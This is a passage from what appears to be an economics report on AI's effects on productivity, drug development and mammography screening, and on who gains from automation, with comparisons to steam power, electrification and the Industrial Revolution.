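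Comparing industries might reveal gains that national averages hide, but the results conflict. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, according to Census surveys. Li finds that professional services have contributed more to national productivity growth than they did before the pandemic, but the other three have not. But the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in information has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

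These studies use different measures and periods, so both could be right. The information sector also includes companies that sell AI, and their rapidly growing sales could raise the sector's productivity even if their customers gained little. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. They found a link between AI and higher productivity across industries, but it was less robust when they changed their assumptions about timing.

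### Steam and electricity were slow too

Small gains four years after ChatGPT are compatible with very large gains later, because the machines of the Industrial Revolution also took a long time to raise productivity much. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated that steam engines, together with the improvements in TFP that came with them, added about 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in Britain between 1760 and 1830. Between 1830 and 1910, they added about 0.3 points a year. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam's largest effect came about a century later, after engineers had developed high-pressure engines that burned much less coal.

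AI's estimated contribution of about 0.1 points a year is therefore already larger than steam's was in its first seventy years. Even at its peak, steam contributed less than half of the 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel forecast for AI. But steam was only one part of the Industrial Revolution, so AI could match steam's contribution without matching that of the whole revolution.

Electricity was slow to raise productivity because factories had to change before they could benefit from it. The economic historian Paul David described this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, so owners built factories several storeys high and arranged the work around the power supply. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric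 motor but kept the belts, which saved little.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, place machines in the order of the work and switch off those they weren't using. But it made little sense to tear down a factory that still worked. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. In the early 1920s they supplied just over half. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites David's finding that the major changes came only after 1914–17. Manufacturing productivity accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of this to the spread of electric motors.

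The software company that He and colleagues studied went through a similar change on a small scale. It achieved most of its gain months after its engineers received the new tools, and only by reorganising how it reviewed code.

Computers followed the same pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) notes that productivity growth picked up about a decade later. Messer, who founded an AI company, expects a similar pickup from AI to take five to eight years.

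### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains. A new technology requires firms to invest in things like new procedures, staff training and better-organised data. Statisticians count the labour that goes into these assets but usually not the assets themselves.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new procedures are worth $1 million, the firm has produced as much as before, but the figures omit a tenth of its output. The next year, the ten employees return to their old jobs, and the new procedures help the firm produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which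 overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on the unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

A 2025 Census Bureau working paper, cited in Messer's article, found this pattern in early industrial uses of AI. The hidden investment can be large. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the assets that accompanied computers and software would have raised American TFP in 2017 by 15.9%, although those assets had built up over decades.

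The J-curve could easily be hiding a few tenths of a percentage point of annual growth now, but it can't plausibly be hiding growth of 10%. For one percentage point of growth to go unmeasured each year, unrecorded investment would have to rise by 1% of GDP, or about $340 billion, every year. After three years, firms would be spending about $1 trillion a year on reorganisation and training, more than spending on the whole data-centre boom.

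Brynjolfsson thinks the dip is already over. In February 2026 he argued that American productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the curve's "harvest phase", as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The fall in adjusted TFP since then and the finding that the pickup mostly predates generative AI count against his view, but the strong third quarter of 2026 supports it.

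### How to tell a slow start from a failure

A technology that disappoints in the long run also has small effects at first. Steam and electricity are well-known slow starters because they eventually succeeded, so we can't use them to judge how often early disappointment is followed by a boom. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power's modest first results could have been mistaken for the start of a J-curve, but very cheap electricity never followed.

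Small productivity gains so far are therefore only weak evidence that AI won't eventually match the Industrial Revolution, but stronger evidence that it won't do so very quickly. Steam took a century to reach its full effect, and electric motors took about forty years. Anyone who uses these precedents to explain today's small gains needs a separate reason to expect the full effect of AI within a decade. AI's rapid improvement and the ease of copying software may be such reasons.

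*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) proposes public statistics for tracking AI's effects. One of the most useful is the gap in productivity growth between industries whose work is highly exposed to AI, such as finance, and those with little exposure, such as construction. The highly exposed industries seem to grow faster, but each group's trend has been fairly steady, so AI may not be the cause. A gap that widened as firms adopted AI would be better evidence. The table lists other measurements that should differ depending on whether AI is raising productivity growth.

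| Measurement | If large gains are coming | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth in industries with high and low exposure to AI | The gap widens as adoption spreads | The gap stays about the same |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | It grows by around 2% a year for several years, as in 1996–2004 | It stays near 0.5% a year |
| Output per worker at early adopters and similar late adopters | Early adopters dip, then pull ahead | Early adopters never pull ahead |
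| Spending on training and reorganisation | It is high now, and output rises as it levels off | It stays low, or firms abandon the projects |
| Software that people actually use | Releases and use catch up with the growth in code | Only the amount of code grows |

GDP and total investment are poor tests of whether AI has raised productivity, because the data-centre boom raises both even if AI has no effect on productivity. Comparing early and late adopters would probably give the earliest answer, since researchers can do this before most firms use AI. They would need to adjust for how well firms are run, because better-run firms tend to adopt new technology first.

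National figures will take longer to show AI's effect. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of fast or slow productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance of a fast period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. The results were similarly mixed when the bank ran the model on data ending in 1997, although the computer boom had already begun and would last until 2004.

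## What could AI do for medicine, and what holds it back?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei imagines prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and an end to most cancers. By powerful AI, he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would plan experiments, direct robots or human assistants and invent new methods, as well as analyse data.

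Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is an example. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria by the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. And most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

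This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because bacteria have many odd features and nobody in 1990 knew which would matter. But a very large AI workforce could investigate far more of them.

Amodei also lists what intelligence can't easily speed up. Cells grow at their own pace, and human trials take years. Good data are scarce, and living things are so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Regulation adds delay, and physical laws can't be broken. He thinks AI will find ways around some of these limits, but they are why he expects discoveries to come ten times as fast rather than a hundred.

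The prediction depends on how discovery combines with slower work. If major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues as before, progress is 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range. But if every advance needs a discovery followed by testing, and each takes half of the total time, making discovery ten times as fast would make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 18 years of progress.

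### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists' experience with current AI looks more like the second case. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

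Checking AI's output uses up part of the saved time. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist who wants to check a protein's predicted function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Robots don't yet help much. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that robots can run some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much harder to automate.

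The survey has weaknesses. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and a company that sells AI led the work. A longer backlog matters only if the ideas in it are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at their quality, though he suspects many are worth considering.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. That is a bad sign for Amodei's argument, which relies on rare discoveries that few people thought promising. But these scientists mostly use AI as an assistant, not as the virtual biologist he describes. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages.

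### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve the compound, and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in a small number of people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the first good evidence of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

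The figures below come from *How to improve R&D productivity*, a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. Each cost is in 2008 dollars and covers one project that completes that stage.

| Stage | Time | Cost | Share that pass | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a compound | 4.5 years | $14 million | 51% | Choosing targets, designing molecules |
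| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | $5 million | 69% | Predicting toxic effects |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | $15 million | 54% | Designing safer molecules beforehand |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | $40 million | 34% | Choosing better targets beforehand |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | $150 million | 70% | Finding suitable patients |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% | Preparing documents |

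At these rates, about 12 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach the market. A later industry study of trials between 2011 and 2020 found about 8. Trials and review take eight of the 13.5 years, and tests in cells and animals take another year. A compound that AI found instantly would still need nine years to reach patients, so Amodei's timetable requires much faster trials too.

Speed also matters less than the failure rate. The next table uses the same figures to compare halving the time and cost of finding a compound with doubling the number of drugs that pass Phase 2. The second change doubles the share of drugs that pass all the trials. The last row assumes that a company starts from nothing and builds up to sending ten drugs into trials every year.

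| | Today | Faster discovery | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from target to approval | 13.5 years | 11.25 years | 13.5 years |
| Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| Spending per approved drug, including failures | $873 million | $764 million | $576 million |
| Approved drugs after 30 years | 19 | 22 | 39 |

Faster discovery brings each drug to patients about two years sooner, but the same share still fail. A company could use the time it saves to find twice as many compounds, which would yield as many new drugs as halving the number of failures per success. But it would have to pay for twice as many trials and find patients for them. These costs leave out the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Including it roughly doubles the cost of a drug and makes saved time more valuable.

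### Rentosertib

The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose rentosertib's target and to design the molecule, so the drug is an unusually good test of what AI adds. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, mostly in older people. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years, and existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it.

According to Insilico Medicine's (2026) announcement of the drug's Phase 3 trial, one program ranked possible targets using genetic and protein data from scarred tissue, maps of how molecules interact, scientific papers and patents. The top-ranked target in its class was TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation that no approved drug for the disease had targeted. A second program generated molecules to block TNIK and helped chemists improve them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets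 fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months, and that a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

The Phase 2a trial, a small, early form of Phase 2, randomly assigned 71 Chinese patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL among the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the rise exceeds the roughly 80 mL that doctors consider important for patients.

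With so few patients, chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo group. From these figures, the difference between the groups is about 119 mL, with an interval of roughly −11 to 249 mL, which includes zero. The 60 mg group also improved the most of the three dose groups. Another group took the same daily amount as two 30 mg doses and improved less, although GEN reported that the benefit increased with the dose. Taking the whole dose at once may work better, or the 60 mg group's larger improvement may be due to chance.

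The drug's side effects are also uncertain. Seven of the 18 patients on the 60 mg dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, though the drug may not have caused all of these events. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

The phase 3 trial should settle much of this by comparing rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico dosed the first patient in September 2026. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company hopes to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030.

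Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so even this plan would take nearly 11 years. AI shortened the discovery stage to 18 months, but the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after this stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The remaining nine years are mostly trials, preparation and review.

A 2024 review of AI-discovered drugs by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate. If both rates held and success rates in later stages matched those in the first table, 22% of AI-discovered drugs that entered trials would reach the market, nearly twice the usual share.

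But ten drugs are too few to tell, and the true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 74%. The pattern does make sense, because AI can design a molecule that the body absorbs well and tolerates, while Phase 2 tests whether the molecule acts on the right target. Researchers need to understand the disease to choose that target.

### Reading mammograms

AI has reached patients sooner in screening, where it can fit into an existing service. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk scans, and two read the others.

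According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, earlier reports from the trial showed that AI support increased the number of cancers detected by 29% and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. More detection isn't always better, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. These cancers tend to be more aggressive.

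Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it succeeded. The increase in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. If the fall in interval cancers is real, it amounts to one fewer case for about every 4,800 women screened. The time saved for radiologists is a more certain gain.

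*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial, conducted in one country with one AI system, had shown that AI increased cancer detection. No trial has yet shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths. In November 2026, England began a much larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

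### Could trials go faster?

Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in trials, but he thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. A common rule of thumb shows why:

patients needed per group ≈ 16 × (variation between patients ÷ effect of the drug)²

In the rentosertib trial, changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of about 180 mL between patients. A trial would need 36 patients per group, twice as many as Phase 2a had, to reliably detect a benefit of 120 mL, and 144 per group to detect 60 mL. Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients needed, so drugs that work very well could get through trials much sooner.

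Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised within nine months, and thinks two months would have been possible. He expects that developing a good drug could take about a year from start to finish. But the virus was spreading so fast that the vaccine trials soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants. Governments also paid for factories before the results were in. Trials for a disease that progresses over years give researchers much less information per month, and rare side effects may appear only after thousands of people have taken a drug.

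Faster recruitment could help without lowering standards. Insilico expects to spend 26 months enrolling patients for Phase 3, more than twice as long as each patient will take the drug. Each of the roughly 50 hospitals would enrol one patient every four months. AI that searched medical records for eligible patients might shorten enrolment, though a rare disease may have few to find.

Trials can also share hospitals and a comparison group. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments this way, and within about three months it found that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. The trial worked partly because hospitals enrolled patients during ordinary care with little paperwork. But companies developing rival drugs have less reason to cooperate on a shared trial.

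A riskier proposal is to approve drugs because they improve a biological marker, without waiting to see whether patients live longer or feel better. In 2021 American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, although its trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. AI might find more reliable markers, or build simulations that predict how a drug will affect people. Researchers would still have to check those predictions against ordinary trials before regulators could rely on them.

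### What longer lives are worth

A cure that gives retired people more years of life adds little to GDP, so economists value longer lives by what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and they use a figure of about $10 million for the United States. They estimate it from choices such as accepting a dangerous job for extra pay.

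In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel extended this method to whole diseases. For each future year, they multiplied the increase in a person's chance of being alive by the value of a year of life at that age. They discounted later years and added up the results for current and future Americans. They estimated that a permanent 1% reduction in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion, roughly four times the country's annual output at the time. On these figures, a $100 billion research programme would break even if it had a one-in-five chance of reducing cancer deaths by 1%.

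The $50 trillion measures how much people value extra life, not money that anyone would receive, and it leaves out the cost of treatment. Murphy and Topel estimated that higher medical spending had offset about 36% of the value of the longer lives Americans gained between 1970 and 2000. The method also extrapolates from people's choices about tiny risks to changes that add years to a life, and it places a higher value on extra life for people who can pay more. The same values strongly affect calculations of how much risk from AI would be worth accepting.

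Murphy and Topel also found that progress against one disease makes progress against others more valuable. Someone who survives cancer at 75 may die of heart disease at 78, so a cure for cancer is worth more if treatments for heart disease improve too.

### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Competing causes of death also explain why a universal cure for cancer would add only about three years to the average American life, as Muehlhauser noted. Slowing ageing could add more, because it would reduce many risks at once. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so a treatment that gave every adult the risk of someone eight years younger would halve that risk and add about seven years to the average life.

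The economists Andrew Scott and Martin Ellison and the biologist David Sinclair estimated in 2021 that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years would be worth $367 trillion. Their figures are so large partly because they include the value of better health as well as longer life. Sinclair has founded companies that work on ageing.

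Medicine has long been able to defeat particular diseases. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, drugs now cure most cases of hepatitis C, and regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. AI has not yet produced a comparable cure, but researchers will know how to test one if it does.

No drug has been shown to slow ageing in people, and the best evidence comes from animals. In 2009 an American government testing programme found that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthened the lives of mice by 9% to 14% even when treatment began late in life. Amodei's essay includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the possible results of powerful AI. He notes that life expectancy also nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing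 ageing.

Zhavoronkov hopes that rentosertib will do both. He says TNIK "looks like a longevity target", and in laboratory experiments, blocking it reduced some signs of ageing in cells. But Insilico says these findings do not establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing therapy. The Phase 3 trial will collect data on patients' proteins, which may show whether the drug affects more than their lungs.

A trial to test whether a drug helps healthy 50-year-olds live longer would take decades. Researchers therefore use "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins or chemical marks on DNA. AI could search for drugs that lower these estimates, but nobody has yet shown that lowering them makes people live longer.

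## Who gained from industrialisation, and who would gain from AI?

New technology can make a country richer for decades before most of its workers share in the gain. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a worker's pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

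| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital. The new methods needed machines, and the growing industrial towns needed houses and roads. Firms could not easily use extra workers in place of this capital, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at only about 0.2 in 1810. Capital therefore became scarce and its owners earned more. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and capital's share of national income from about 20% to over 40%.

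High profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists invested about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose from 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to go with the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Population growth had delayed this, because each extra worker needed equipment and housing. In Allen's simulation without the population boom, wages keep up with output.

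### Did wages really stand still?

Historians still disagree about how far wages fell behind. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39%, and notes that Allen's price index gives a wage rise of 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf find a much larger wage rise of 35% over the same years, and Gregory Clark finds 46.5%. Allen replies that wage growth still paused when he uses Clark's price index, though the pause is milder.

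Part of the disagreement is about which prices to compare pay with. Workers spent much of their pay on food and rent, while factories made cloth and other goods that were getting cheaper. Crafts finds that between 1770 and 1840, pay rose by 27% relative to the cost of living but by 40% relative to the price of everything Britain produced. Output per worker rose by 44%. Employers therefore paid workers almost the same share of output as before, although workers' living standards rose much less than output per worker.

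On these figures, labour's share of national income was 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. Capital's share rose from 17% to 31%, and almost all of that gain came out of landowners' share. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution offers little support for the fear that AI will shrink labour's share, but he agrees that living standards lagged behind output.

National averages also leave out what happened to particular trades. When machines began to spin cotton, yarn became cheap and demand for handloom weavers rose sharply. Crafts reports that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms took over the weaving, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

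### Shorter lives in the cities

Wage figures also don't measure the damage to workers' health. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in Britain's largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, while the national average was about 40. People moved to these cities for higher wages, so part of the extra pay compensated them for a greater risk of early death. Life expectancy there did not clearly pass its 1820s level until the 1870s, after cities began building sewers and supplying cleaner water.

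Adult height is another measure of health, because hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that British army recruits born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s. This evidence is weaker than the mortality figures because recruits were volunteers, and the tallest and healthiest men may have stayed out of the army when civilian jobs paid well.

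### Countries that fell behind

Most of the world waited much longer than British workers for incomes to rise. Angus Maddison's estimates imply that between 1820 and 1913 income per person nearly tripled in Britain, rose by about a quarter in India and fell slightly in China. Historians call this widening gap the Great Divergence. Paul Bairoch estimated that China and India together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 but only about 8% in 1900. Cheap British cloth had put many Indian spinners and weavers out of work.

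The causes are disputed. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose 2000 book *The Great Divergence* popularised the term, argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until around 1800. In his view, England pulled ahead because it had accessible coal and could import food and cotton from the Americas. Later estimates suggest the gap opened before then. Allen has argued elsewhere that the first machines paid for themselves only where wages were high and coal was cheap, so low-wage countries had little reason to buy them. Colonial rule also prevented India from protecting its industries with tariffs.

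Japan, South Korea and China later caught up partly by exporting goods made with cheap labour. AI could help poor countries by giving anyone with a phone access to medical or technical advice. But if machines in rich countries do the work for less, poor countries could lose the chance to grow by exporting such goods.

### Institutions or growth?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers don't automatically benefit from higher productivity. They say wages rise when technology creates new work for people, and when workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Early textile machinery mostly replaced skilled workers, and unions were illegal until 1824. Later in the century, railways created many new kinds of jobs, unions gained full legal status, and most working men won the vote.

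Their starkest example is the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. It made cotton farming far more profitable in the American South. Enslaved people there grew much of the cotton for Britain's mills, and higher productivity only made slavery more profitable. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

Growth probably started the eventual rise in free workers' wages, and institutions affected how much workers gained from that growth. British wages were already rising by the 1840s, well before the reforms of 1867 and 1871 gave many urban workers the vote and secured the legal position of unions. Allen's model also reproduces the timing of the rise without any change in workers' political power. But wages grew almost twice as fast after 1860 as in the previous 30 years, and better sanitation and cheap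 imported grain depended on political decisions.

Both explanations depend on employers needing workers, and AI could remove that need. More capital raises wages if someone has to operate it, and a strike is a threat only if the employer can't replace the strikers.

### Some of the tasks or all of them

Handloom weavers prospered when machines took over spinning, the step before weaving, but lost their livelihoods when machines took over weaving too. Charles Jones applies the same distinction to modern jobs. Automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay, as it may for radiologists, because workers can spend all their time on the remaining tasks. Automating every task lowers pay, as Jones expects for Uber drivers.

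Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* summarises a 2025 article that found radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of this work, each radiologist could handle 56% more patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless demand for scans grew by at least 56%. Demand has been strong, and average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after inflation.

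But only 48% of radiologists used AI, so AI probably explains little of that increase. Fortune (2026) points to an ageing population and wider health insurance. The case is only weak evidence that automating part of a job raises pay.

Robotaxis may already be reducing drivers' work and pay. In five metropolitan areas with robotaxis, human drivers completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in late 2025 than a year earlier, according to Quartz. Gridwise (2026), which tracks drivers' earnings, found that hourly pay was falling in three of the five while rising nationwide. Gridwise warns that its data can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those markets.

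Whether machines can do all tasks or only most of them matters even more for the whole economy. The table uses the weak-links equation with σ = 0.5. It starts with people doing every task, then has machines take over some tasks at a quarter of what workers used to cost. It assumes that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Average wage, compared with the start |
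|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 times |
| 75% | 6.25 times |
| 90% | 30 times |
| 100% | 1 |

Wages rise faster and faster as people concentrate on the few tasks that hold back everything else. Once machines can do those tasks too, human work is no longer scarce, and each worker earns only what they could produce alone.

Machines also have to be much cheaper than people for workers to gain. If they cost 95% as much, automating half the tasks raises the average wage by only 5%, while half the workforce has to find new work. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) likewise argues that automation can be good for workers if machines vastly outperform them.

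Real workers can't move freely between jobs, however. According to Conversable Economist, the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and the job then disappeared. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the cities that had automated their exchanges in earlier decades. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards found other jobs at about the usual rate, but ten years later many former operators were in worse-paid work or had no job.

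### If machines could do all valuable work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and steadily growing computing power. He finds that wages stay above zero but have a ceiling. If it takes $20 of computing to do what an accountant does in an hour, nobody will pay an accountant more than $20 an hour. Some work, such as live performance, may stay with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power, but the same ceiling applies to its pay.

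Output grows with computing power while wages don't, so labour's share of income eventually falls towards zero. Its upper limit is:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Q is the economy's total computing power, and H is the amount needed to replace everyone's work. Restrepo puts current computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. For 8 billion people, Q would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million before labour's share had to fall below half. That would take 16 to 23 years if computing power doubled every year. The fall could come much sooner if AI needs less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

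Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside it. But this applies to workers as a group, and many individuals could still lose. The argument also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Workers also need land, energy and machines, and a zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other inputs are scarce, though he thinks AGI would help expand their supply.

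How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a task. Workers whose skills are still needed may earn a large premium until their last task is automated, when their pay drops sharply.

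Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a similar range of outcomes in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. If there is a most complex task and machines reach it, wages rise for a time and then collapse. Wages can fall even earlier if automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds new capital. Allen describes a similar shortage of capital in his account of the 1800s, but in Korinek and Suh's model more capital would raise wages again only while some work still needed people.

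Who gets most of the income could therefore depend on a few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labour's share goes to zero if machines eventually do everything. If a small set of tasks always needs people, capital's share goes to zero instead, because everything machines do becomes so cheap.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The large fall in labour's share of income that many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026, according to Haver Analytics. The clearest warning concerns young workers. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

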